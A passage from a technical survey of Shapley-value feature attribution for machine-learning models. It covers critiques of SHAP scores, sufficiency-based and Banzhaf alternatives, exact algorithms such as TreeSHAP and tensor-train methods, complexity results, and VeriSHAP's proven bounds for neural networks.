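The natural reply is that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through the change in the model's expected prediction when a feature's value becomes known, so the tree's scores explain how the output got from its average of $\tfrac34$ to 1, not what guarantees that it is 1. Learning $x_2 = 1$ first raises the expectation by $\tfrac12$, to $\tfrac54$. Learning $x_1 = 1$ raises the expectation from $\tfrac34$ to 1 if $x_2$ is unknown, but lowers it from $\tfrac54$ to 1 if $x_2 = 1$ is already known, and the two effects cancel. Janzing and colleagues defended interventional SHAP against a different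 objection in a similar way.

The defense quoted in Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview is weaker. It rests on SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues correctly reply that popularity can't establish rigor.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) make the better objection, in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, that expected values depend on regions of the input space that don't affect the prediction. Once $x_1 = 1$, the tree can't reach the leaf with the value $-\tfrac12$, yet changing that leaf's value changes both scores. This is a good reason not to use SHAP to find out what guarantees an output. But the leaf also affects the average output, so an explanation of why the output differs from the average has to depend on it.

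Relevance also has a weakness, which is that it is all or nothing. Suppose the tree's output at $(1,0)$ were 1.001 instead of 1. Feature 1 alone would no longer guarantee the output exactly, so feature 2 would become relevant, even though the SHAP scores would change by less than 0.001. Allowing a small tolerance in the output prevents the jump in this case, but the same jump then occurs when a difference in output just exceeds the tolerance.

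The counterexample therefore shows that a common interpretation of SHAP scores is wrong, but not that the scores themselves are wrong. An applicant who wants to know which entries settled a rejection is asking about sufficiency, and a SHAP ranking can point them to the wrong entry. SHAP scores do explain why a customer's premium is above average.

### A value function built from sufficiency

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the mismatch on the value function and not on Shapley's rule. Switching to baseline SHAP doesn't reliably fix it. In the tree example, the baseline $(0,1)$ gives the scores $-\tfrac12$ and 0, but the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $\tfrac12$ and 1. They propose a value function that ignores the size of the output:

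$$v_{\text{suf}}(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This turns the explanation into a voting game, in which a coalition of features wins if it is sufficient and loses otherwise. A feature's *corrected SHAP score* is the fraction of all feature orderings in which adding that feature to the ones before it makes the coalition sufficient. In the tree example, feature 1 always does this, so the scores are $(1, 0)$.

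When a prediction has more than one sufficient reason, Shapley values divide the credit among the features in those reasons. At the input $(1,1,1)$, the network $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ from the previous section has the minimal sufficient reasons $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Feature 1 completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders of adding the features, and features 2 and 3 do so in one each, so the scores are $(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$.

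The corrected scores have three properties that the critics want:

- **They track relevance.** An irrelevant feature never makes a coalition sufficient, so it gets zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, when it joins the other members of a minimal sufficient reason. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and nothing can cancel.
- **They don't depend on the numerical outputs.** Changing the other outputs leaves the scores the same, as long as none of them becomes equal to the output being explained.
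- **They work for categories.** A classifier's labels don't need numerical values, whereas an expected value requires them.

The corrected scores don't depend on the model's numerical outputs, so although they are efficient, they add up to $v_{\text{suf}}(N) - v_{\text{suf}}(\varnothing) = 1$ rather than to a change in the model's output. A customer therefore can't use them to find out how many dollars each feature added to a premium.

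### Banzhaf scores and partial guarantees

Other rules for measuring voting power can replace Shapley's. The *Banzhaf index* averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight, instead of over orders of arrival. For the same network it gives $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. These values add up to $\tfrac54$ instead of 1, so the index isn't efficient. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that several earlier scores based on sufficient reasons are also voting-power indices, but leaves open which index suits explanation best.

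All these scores treat insufficient coalitions alike, although some come much closer to a guarantee than others. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, therefore count *adversarial examples*. In their scheme, these are inputs that get a different prediction and differ from the original on exactly the features in one minimal contrastive reason. Fixing any feature in that reason excludes them all. If the minimal contrastive reasons are $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ and reason $Y_j$ has $w_j$ adversarial examples, the value function is

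$$v_{\text{adv}}(S) = \frac1m \sum_{j\,:\,S \cap Y_j \neq \varnothing} w_j.$$

In the paper's example, the contrastive reasons $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ have 1, 4 and 2 adversarial examples, respectively. Any two features are sufficient, so each feature has a corrected SHAP score of $\tfrac13$. Under the new value function, features 1, 2 and 3 have Shapley values of $\tfrac56$, $\tfrac12$ and 1. Feature 3 ranks first because fixing it excludes six of the seven adversarial examples.

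The Banzhaf version gives the same numbers here, but the two versions differ when a contrastive reason has three or more features. Each feature in a reason with $k$ features gets $1/k$ of the reason's weight under Shapley's rule and $1/2^{k-1}$ under Banzhaf's. Both versions give nonzero scores to exactly the relevant features, because every relevant feature belongs to some contrastive reason and no irrelevant feature does.

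### The cost of tracking relevance

Any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features also identifies the relevant ones, so computing it is at least as hard as deciding relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* applies this argument to a class of Boolean circuits for which exact SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute. Deciding relevance for these circuits is NP-complete, so no such score can be computed for them in polynomial time unless P = NP.

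Decision trees are easier because an algorithm can list all of a tree's minimal contrastive reasons in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues prove that computing their scores based on adversarial examples then takes polynomial time too. The 2026 overview reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the corrected SHAP scores. For a neural network, each coalition would also need a verifier query.

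Marques-Silva and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, makes two approximations to avoid this computation. It samples random orders of arrival instead of using all of them. In their experiments, it used enough samples to bring each estimate within 0.0015 of the true value with probability 98.5%. It also checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs rather than against the model. A set passes if every sampled input that matches it gets the same prediction.

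Sampling inputs can give credit to an irrelevant feature, whereas sampling orders can't, because such a feature adds nothing in any order. Suppose the sample for the regression tree contains $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ but not $(0,1)$. The only sampled input with $x_2 = 1$ is then $(1,1)$ itself, so feature 2 appears sufficient, and the scores become $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The guarantee that irrelevant features score zero therefore holds for the sample but not for the model, as Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge.

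### Comparing the two rankings in practice

They compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software on eleven datasets, using 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 handwritten digits from MNIST. Both programs used the same sampled inputs. The measure of agreement, *rank-biased overlap*, runs from 0 to 1 and here covers the top five features, with the most weight on the highest ranks. These are six of the datasets:

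| Dataset | Mean overlap | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 0.84 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| mux6 | 0.70 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| corral | 0.53 | 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| adult | 0.37 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| coil2000 | 0.05 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | 0.00 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

Marques-Silva and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" between the rankings and take this as practical evidence that SHAP misleads. The 2026 overview repeats the results and calls for reassessing the most significant conclusions researchers have drawn with SHAP. But the overlap for iris is high, and low overlap is expected when two programs estimate different quantities. Low overlap also can't show which ranking is more useful.

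The approximations may also add to the disagreement on the larger datasets. The 2023 study of six datasets found that the SHAP software ranked features in the same order as exact SHAP scores for only 3.5% of inputs. nuSHAP's sample for MNIST contained about 2,900 images, a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so sufficiency in the sample may differ greatly from sufficiency for the model.

The comparison is cleanest on corral and mux6, which have only 64 possible inputs each. The samples covered nearly all of these inputs, and the SHAP software used its exact algorithm. The overlaps of 0.53 and 0.70 therefore mostly reflect the difference between the two definitions.

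## Model classes whose Shapley values can be computed exactly

The corral and mux6 models have six features each, so a program can find their exact SHAP values by evaluating all 64 coalitions. A model with 100 features has about $10^{30}$ coalitions. A program can still compute exact values for some models of that size, because their structure allows it to calculate the sum over coalitions without evaluating each one.

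### How structure shortens the sum

Shapley values are linear in the model, so a program can compute them for a sum of simple models by computing each model's values separately and adding the results. Under baseline and interventional SHAP, a feature gets no credit from a model in the sum that doesn't use it. A model that uses $r$ of the $n$ features therefore needs $2^r$ coalition values instead of $2^n$.

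A second saving comes from the Shapley weights, which depend only on the size of the coalition. A program doesn't need each coalition's value, only the total for each size. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, show how to find these totals when the features are independent. Suppose each feature keeps its actual value with probability $q$ and otherwise takes a random one. The expected output is then

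$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\,V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of size $k$. This is an ordinary average output, only with altered probabilities for the features. Computing it for $n+1$ values of $q$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, and solving them gives every $V_k$. To get the Shapley value of feature $i$, a program does this for the other features twice, once with feature $i$ present and once with it missing.

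When features are independent, SHAP values can be computed efficiently for a class of models if and only if the models' average output can. The "only if" part holds because SHAP values sum to the output minus the average output. Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees and several kinds of logical circuit meet this condition.

Products pass it too, and they have a more direct formula. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, consider value functions of the form $v(S) = \prod_{j \in S} u_j$, in which each present feature multiplies the value by its own factor. Give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already there with probability $t$, so its expected factor is $1 - t + tu_j$. The arrivals are independent, so the expected product is the product of the expected factors:

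$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i}(1 - t + tu_j)\,dt.$$

Suppose an insurer charges $100 and multiplies it by 2 for a young driver, 1.5 for a sports car and 1.2 for a city address. A customer with all three pays $360. The integral of $(1 + 0.5t)(1 + 0.2t)$ from 0 to 1 is 1.3833, so the Shapley value of the driver's age is $138.33. The values for the car and the address are $83.33 and $38.33, and the three values add up to the $260 the customer pays above the $100 base price, up to rounding.

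The function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree $n-1$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the integral exactly with $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ points. On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact rule took Mohammadi and colleagues about five minutes per explanation. Allowing an error of $10^{-6}$ per feature cut this to 0.36 seconds, using fewer points, which they proved were enough for that accuracy. Neither guarantee covers floating-point rounding error.

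### Linear models and pairwise terms

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_jx_j$, adding feature $i$ to any coalition just replaces its average value $\mu_i$ with its actual value, so

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i).$$

This is the interventional value even when features are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It fails for conditional SHAP, where fixing one feature changes the expected values of the others.

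Explainable boosting machines, a popular kind of additive model, add functions of one feature to functions of two. A one-feature term $f_i$ gives its feature $f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(z_i)]$. A two-feature term $g(x_1,x_2)$ is a game with two players, and Filom and colleagues, in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, write out its Shapley values. Their formula is equivalent to

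$$\phi_1 = \mathbb{E}[g(x_1,z_2)] - \mathbb{E}[g(z_1,z_2)] + \tfrac12 I,$$

$$I = g(x_1,x_2) - \mathbb{E}[g(x_1,z_2)] - \mathbb{E}[g(z_1,x_2)] + \mathbb{E}[g(z_1,z_2)].$$

Feature 1's Shapley value is the change it produces alone plus half of the interaction $I$, which is the change that neither feature produces by itself. The other half of $I$ is included in feature 2's Shapley value.

For $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with background records $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the term $x_1$ gives feature 1 $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. For the term $2x_1x_2$, the output is 2 and the three averages are all 1, so neither feature adds anything alone and $I = 1$. Each feature gets half of $I$, which is 0.5. The totals are 1 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, matching the interventional values found earlier by listing all four coalitions.

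### TreeSHAP

A decision tree is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf is a product of conditions. The original, path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses this structure, although Lundberg and colleagues described the algorithm as tracking how many coalitions flow into each leaf.

Each feature $j$ on the path to a leaf has two numbers. The first, $o_j$, is 1 if the input passes all of the path's tests on that feature and 0 if it fails any. The second, $z_j$, is the share of training records that took the path's branch at a split on that feature, multiplied over all such splits. A leaf with the value $c$ then adds

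$$c\prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

to the value of coalition $S$, where $j$ runs over the features on the path. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at the root with an empty list of features, and go down every branch.
2. At each split, add the tested feature to the list with its $o_j$ and $z_j$. If the path has already tested that feature, remove the old entry and insert a combined one.
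3. Keep a separate running total for each coalition size. These totals are the coefficients of $\prod_j (z_j + o_jy)$, where the power of $y$ counts the features present.
4. At a leaf, take each feature $i$ on the list in turn. Divide its factor out of the polynomial, weight the remaining coefficients by the Shapley weights for their sizes, and multiply the sum by $c(o_i - z_i)$.
5. Add up the results over all leaves and all trees.

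In model A of the fever-and-cough example, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has a non-zero value, 80. For a patient with both, $o = 1$ and $z = \tfrac12$ for each symptom, so the polynomial is $(\tfrac12 + y)^2$. Dividing out the factor for fever leaves $\tfrac12 + y$. With two features, subsets of size 0 and 1 both have weight $\tfrac12$, which gives $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$. Multiplying by $80(1 - \tfrac12)$ gives 30, the SHAP value found earlier for fever.

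A path in a tree of depth $D$ has at most $D$ features. Dividing out one factor takes about $D$ steps, and this is done for up to $D$ features at each leaf. The running time for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each is therefore proportional to $TLD^2$, whereas evaluating every coalition of $M$ features takes time proportional to $TL2^M$. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

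The integral formula also works here because a leaf is a product. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein et al., 2026) uses it instead of the totals by size. A path with ten features needs only five quadrature points.

### The interventional version

These results are exact for a value function that depends on the tree's layout, as the two-tree example showed. Suppose 40% of patients in the fever-and-cough example have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. The path-dependent version gives fever 36 and cough 12 because the tree tests fever first. Interventional SHAP gives each symptom 24.

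The interventional version of TreeSHAP compares the input with one background record at a time. For each leaf, let $A$ be the features on which only the input passes the tests leading to that leaf, and $B$ the features on which only the record does. If both fail the tests on some feature, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf. Otherwise, a mixture reaches it exactly when every feature in $A$ comes from the input and every feature in $B$ comes from the record.

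So a feature in $A$ brings in the leaf's value $c$ if it arrives after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$. A feature in $B$ removes that value if it is the first of $B$ to arrive and all of $A$ is already present. With $a$ features in $A$ and $b$ in $B$, counting orders gives the credits

$$+c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \ \text{ for each feature in } A, \qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \ \text{ for each feature in } B.$$

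Fever and cough get 40 each when the baseline is a patient with neither symptom. Fever gets all 80 when the baseline patient has only a cough, and nothing when the baseline patient has a fever, with or without a cough. Averaging over the background data gives fever $0.4 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 80 = 24$.

The running time is proportional to $TL$ times the number of background records. Wettenstein and colleagues say the path-dependent version remains more widely used, despite its inconsistency, because it is faster. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the SHAP software package limits the background data to 100 records. The paper's algorithm processes the background data once for all predictions instead of once per prediction, but its running time includes a term that grows as $3^D$, so it suits shallow trees.

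### A formula for symmetric trees

CatBoost, a widely used program for training tree ensembles, builds *symmetric* trees, in which every split on a given level tests the same feature against the same threshold. A tree with $m$ levels therefore divides the inputs into a grid, and a string of $m$ bits identifies each leaf.

The grid makes all background records in one leaf interchangeable, because mixing any of them with the input leads to the same leaf. A program can therefore replace the records with the share of training data in each leaf, which CatBoost stores with the model. Let $s$ be the leaf the input reaches, $u$ the leaf a background record reaches, and $\ell$ the leaf a mixture of the two reaches. Let $c_\ell$ be the value of leaf $\ell$ and $p_u$ the share of the data in leaf $u$. Filom and colleagues' formula for one tree amounts to

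$$\phi_i = \sum_{(\ell,u)\,:\,i \in A} c_\ell\,p_u\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \;-\; \sum_{(\ell,u)\,:\,i \in B} c_\ell\,p_u\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

Here $A$ contains the features on which $\ell$ matches $s$ but not $u$, $B$ contains those on which it matches $u$ but not $s$, and every feature of $\ell$ must match at least one of $s$ and $u$. The formula uses only leaf values and leaf shares, so it needs no background data. Model A is symmetric, and its leaf shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give fever $80(0.4 \times \tfrac12 + 0.1 \times 1) = 24$, as before.

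The sum has at most $2 \cdot 3^{m-1}$ terms, which is 486 for a tree with six levels. All inputs in a leaf get the same values from that tree, so each leaf's values can be calculated once and stored in a table. Explaining a new prediction then takes one lookup per tree. If the population changes after training, the stored shares have to be updated and the tables rebuilt.

Adding enough splits can make any decision tree symmetric. But the original tree doesn't store the share of the data in each new region, so the calculation needs data again.

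### Tensor networks

A function of $n$ features with ten possible values each is a table with $10^n$ entries. A *tensor network* stores such a table as a web of small arrays, and a program recovers an entry by multiplying the arrays and summing over the indices they share. If the arrays form a chain, the network is a *tensor train*:

$$f(x) = G_1[x_1]\,G_2[x_2]\cdots G_n[x_n].$$

Each feature's value selects one matrix, and the first and last are a row and a column, so the product is a single number. For example,

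$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ x_2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the first two arrays gives $(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$, so the chain computes a running total from left to right. A longer sum needs more matrices of the same size.

When features are independent, SHAP for a tensor train works like SHAP for a product, with matrices instead of numbers. A present feature $j$ contributes the matrix $G_j[x_j]$, and a missing one contributes the average matrix $\bar G_j$. Suppose each feature arrives at a uniformly random time in $[0,1]$. When feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature $j$ is present with probability $t$, so its expected matrix is $(1-t)\bar G_j + tG_j[x_j]$. Integrating feature $i$'s expected marginal contribution over $t$ gives its exact Shapley value.

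*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) also covers dependent features by storing the data distribution as a tensor train. Another tensor train holds the Shapley weights. For each feature, a small array passes on the input's value if the feature is in the coalition, and a value drawn from the data distribution if it is not. Joining these pieces produces a single chain that contains the exact SHAP values.

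The chain also makes parallel computation fast. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so many processors can multiply neighboring pairs at once, then repeat with the results, reducing a thousand matrices to one in ten rounds. The paper proves that the whole SHAP calculation is in the class NC², so with a polynomial number of processors, its running time grows as the square of the logarithm of the input size. Decision trees, regression ensembles and linear models inherit this result because a program can convert them into tensor trains. For a tree, the chain checks every path at once, feature by feature. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, however, computing SHAP is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, because these networks can encode any such formula.

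TN-SHAP, a method with a similar name, has a weaker guarantee. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) fit a tensor network to imitate another model near the input, then compute Shapley values for the network rather than the original model. They evaluate the network with feature $i$ switched on and off while scaling the other features by a common factor. Repeating this for $n$ different factors gives the totals for each coalition size. The method ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than a sampling method of comparable accuracy.

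Shapley values computed from an imitation of a model are exact for the imitation but may differ from the original model's. If every coalition value of the imitation is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a feature with a computed Shapley value of 0.08 could have a true value of −0.02. The $\varepsilon$ bound must hold for all $2^n$ coalitions of the $n$ features, so a good fit on test points doesn't establish it.

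### The complexity map

Marzouk and colleagues classified the worst-case difficulty of SHAP by model, value function and data distribution. This table gives their results for explaining single predictions:

| Model | Value function | Independent features | Fixed dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, regression tree ensemble, weighted automaton | Baseline, interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
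| Same models | Conditional | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Tree ensemble that classifies by vote | Baseline | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Same model | Interventional, conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Sigmoid network | Baseline | hard | hard | hard |
| Same model | Interventional | NP-hard | hard | NP-hard |
| Same model | Conditional | NP-hard | – | NP-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Baseline | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
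| Same model | Interventional | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| Same model | Conditional | NP-hard | – | NP-hard |

A *#P-hard* problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and a *coNP-hard* one is at least as hard as proving that a formula has none. "Hard" on its own means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Baseline SHAP doesn't use a distribution, so its entries are the same in every column. A weighted automaton reads a sequence and multiplies one matrix per symbol, much like a tensor train. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes from one feature to the next and influences each value. Hidden Markov models include independent features and fixed datasets as special cases, so the polynomial results in the last column cover far more than TreeSHAP does.

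The dashes mark combinations that the table leaves open. Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved the one for sigmoid networks #P-hard.

### Why conditional SHAP is harder for trees

For a decision tree and a fixed dataset, interventional SHAP can be computed in polynomial time, but computing conditional SHAP is NP-hard. Interventional SHAP averages over the same records, with the same weights, for every coalition. Conditional SHAP averages only over the records that match the input on the coalition's features, so each coalition has its own set of records and divisor. A program can calculate any one of these averages in a single pass over the data, but the sum over all coalitions doesn't simplify as it does for interventional SHAP.

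The difficulty comes from the data, because it remains even for a model that outputs one feature unchanged. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for a *naive Bayes* distribution, in which one feature influences all the others and nothing else links them. Suppose the model outputs whether a patient has a disease, and the other features are symptoms the disease makes more likely. The probability of disease is easy to compute for any one set of symptoms. But if the symptoms are strong enough evidence, this probability jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 once their combined weight passes a threshold. The Shapley value then depends on how many sets of symptoms pass the threshold, and counting them can be as hard as the NP-complete problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

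Computing conditional SHAP values for a dataset is also #P-hard. The path-dependent TreeSHAP algorithm was meant to compute conditional expectations, and therefore no corrected version can do so exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP.

### Adding scores and counting votes

A regression ensemble adds the outputs of its trees, so by linearity a program can compute each tree's Shapley values separately and add them. This does not work for the final label of a majority-vote classifier, because comparing the vote total with a threshold is not a linear operation.

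Marzouk and colleagues prove that even baseline SHAP is NP-hard to compute for tree ensembles that decide by majority vote. They start from a logical formula with $m$ clauses, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and add one extra feature. For each clause they build a tree that votes "yes" when the clause holds and the extra feature is 1. They then add $m-1$ trees that always vote "no". A "yes" majority therefore requires all $m$ clause trees, so the ensemble outputs "yes" only if the whole formula holds.

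Let the input be all ones and the baseline all zeros. The coalitions of the original features correspond to all possible assignments of the variables, and adding the extra feature changes the model's output only for assignments that satisfy the formula. The extra feature's Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a solution exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

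Averaging the trees' class probabilities avoids this difficulty, because an average is still a sum over the trees. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds the same difference between regression and classification for additive models. Computing SHAP values takes polynomial time for regression, under mild conditions on the inputs, but is intractable for classification.

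In logistic regression, the difficulty of computing exact SHAP values depends on whether the output is expressed as log odds, odds or a probability. The log odds are linear in the features, so each SHAP value takes one multiplication. The odds are a product, so the integral formula applies. For the probability, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard even when the features are independent. A report that gives exact attributions for a logistic or boosted-tree classifier should therefore state the output unit, which is usually log odds.

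### Neural networks

A logistic regression is a single sigmoid neuron, so that result also makes computing SHAP values hard for sigmoid networks. The proof uses the number-partitioning problem. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6, and a neuron with three yes-or-no inputs, one for each number, can output almost exactly 1 if the selected numbers add up to more than 3 and almost exactly 0 otherwise. Large enough weights make the change from 0 to 1 as sharp as necessary.

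Three of the eight possible selections have sums above 3, so the neuron's average output is $\tfrac38$. If no selection added up to exactly 3, each selection and its complement would fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the average would be $\tfrac12$. The number of solutions, meaning selections that add up to exactly 3, can be calculated from the shortfall of $\tfrac18$ as $16 \times \tfrac18 = 2$. These are $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. SHAP values add up to the output minus the average, so a fast way to compute them would also give a fast way to count the solutions for any list of numbers.

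For baseline SHAP, Marzouk and colleagues use a voting problem instead. The neuron models a council whose members have different numbers of votes, and a member's Shapley value exceeds a certain small threshold only if that member's votes can change a result. Deciding whether a member's votes can never change a result is coNP-complete.

*Binarized* networks restrict both weights and activations to −1 and 1. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* shows that computing exact SHAP values for them takes polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer has a fixed maximum, however deep the network is. Limiting the depth instead doesn't give this guarantee, because one hidden layer with enough neurons can encode the clauses of a logical formula.

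The proof converts the network into a tensor train. Each neuron fires if at least $R$ of its inputs have the right sign, so the tensor train only has to count up to about $R$ for each neuron. Tracking these counts jointly for a layer of $W$ neurons takes about $R^W$ states. With $R = 5$, that is 125 states for three neurons and about $10^{14}$ for twenty. The calculation is practical for deep networks with many inputs if both $R$ and $W$ are small, but most networks in use are far too wide.

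### What hardness leaves open for one network

These theorems show that no algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for every network in a class in polynomial time, unless P = NP. Particular networks can still be easy. One with 15 inputs has only 32,768 coalitions. Another may have thousands of inputs but use only a few of them, which an analyst can sometimes prove from the weights.

The proofs can also use constructions that are unlike trained models. Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers are very large. If they are small whole numbers, a program can tabulate how many selections produce each possible sum. The same method gives exact SHAP values for a neuron with small whole-number weights and independent yes-or-no inputs. Rounding a trained neuron's weights to small whole numbers would make its SHAP values easy to compute, but they would be exact only for the rounded neuron.

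Even when exact Shapley values are hard to compute, it can still be possible to prove something useful about them. For a particular network, Boetius and colleagues' bounds may be narrow enough to show which of two features has the larger Shapley value.

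## Proven bounds on the Shapley values of neural networks

Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, VeriSHAP, computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value, then narrows the gap until the user stops it or the two bounds meet. The slightly earlier *Don't Lie to Me* (2023) propagated bounds through image classifiers to find the pixels that drive a decision, covering an entire set of perturbations instead of a sample. Its scores are based on robustness rather than Shapley values, which are harder to bound because they involve a sum over exponentially many coalitions, and each term is usually an average over background data.

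### Bounding many coalitions at once

Bound propagation works on ranges of numbers, but a coalition is a set of features. VeriSHAP therefore represents a coalition as a *mask* $m$, a list with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each one that is missing. For a background record $z$, the network receives the input

$$m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot z,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. A 1 selects the feature's actual value and a 0 selects the background value. The average output over all background records is the interventional value function, and a single record gives baseline SHAP.

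VeriSHAP then lets the entries of the mask take any value from 0 to 1. An entry of 0.5 puts a feature halfway between its actual and background values, which doesn't correspond to any coalition. The coalitions are the corners of this box of masks, so a bound that holds throughout the box holds for every coalition, though including the other masks can make it looser. On three datasets with 12 to 20 features, where Boetius and colleagues could list every coalition, the other masks loosened the bounds very little compared with the error from propagating bounds through the network.

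To explain feature $i$, VeriSHAP divides the coalitions of the other features into groups. All the coalitions in a group include certain features and exclude certain others, while the remaining features are undecided. The group's box has mask entries of 1 for the included features, 0 for the excluded ones, and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the undecided ones. Bound propagation over this box gives a lower limit $\underline{\Delta}_B$ and an upper limit $\overline{\Delta}_B$ on what feature $i$ adds to any coalition in the group $B$. The bound theorem is then

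$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_B,$$

where $\Lambda_B$ is the total Shapley weight of the coalitions in $B$. It holds because the Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions with positive weights, so replacing each contribution with its group's lower limit can only reduce the average, and using the upper limit can only raise it.

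A group may contain billions of coalitions, so the program needs a way to find $\Lambda_B$ without adding up their weights. If the group has $s$ decided features, of which $r$ are included, then

$$\Lambda_B = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

The formula doesn't involve the number of undecided features. If features arrive in random order, the coalition of features that arrive before feature $i$ belongs to the group when it contains the $r$ included features and the $s - r$ excluded ones arrive after $i$. This happens in $r!\,(s-r)!$ of the $(s+1)!$ possible orders of feature $i$ and the $s$ decided features, which gives the same fraction. With two decided features, for example, the groups that include both or neither each have weight $\tfrac13$, and the two groups that include just one each have weight $\tfrac16$.

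For one feature, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all the coalitions in one group, with a weight of 1.
2. Bound feature $i$'s contribution over the group's box.
3. Add up the weighted limits of all the groups to get bounds on the Shapley value.
4. If the bounds are narrow enough, stop. Otherwise, choose the group with the largest $\Lambda_B(\overline{\Delta}_B - \underline{\Delta}_B)$, which adds the most to the gap.
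5. Split this group on an undecided feature, into coalitions that include it and coalitions that exclude it, and return to step 2 for each half.

In step 5, Boetius and colleagues split on the feature to which the contribution could be most sensitive, according to bounds on its gradient.

### A worked example

Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

at the input $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Because the input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, the mask is itself the network's input.

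For feature 1, the only other feature is feature 2. With the mask entry $m_2$, feature 1 contributes

$$\max(0,\ 1 + m_2 - 1) - \max(0,\ 0 + m_2 - 1).$$

As $m_2$ ranges from 0 to 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second is always 0. The first bounds on the Shapley value are therefore $[0,1]$.

Splitting on feature 2 leaves two groups with one coalition each. Feature 1 contributes 1 if feature 2 is present and 0 if it is missing. Each group has weight $\tfrac12$, so both bounds become $\tfrac12$, the exact value.

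### When the bounds meet early

The algorithm always terminates because there are only $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other features. Once each coalition has its own group, every box is a single point and the bounds equal the exact Shapley value. The algorithm can therefore reach any chosen precision in a finite number of steps. That number can be exponential in the number of features, so VeriSHAP is useful for large problems only if the bounds become narrow much sooner.

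In a linear model, feature $i$ adds the same amount to every coalition. Linear bound propagation, the approach used in CROWN, is exact for linear functions, so the lower and upper bounds on the feature's Shapley value both equal this amount in the first round.

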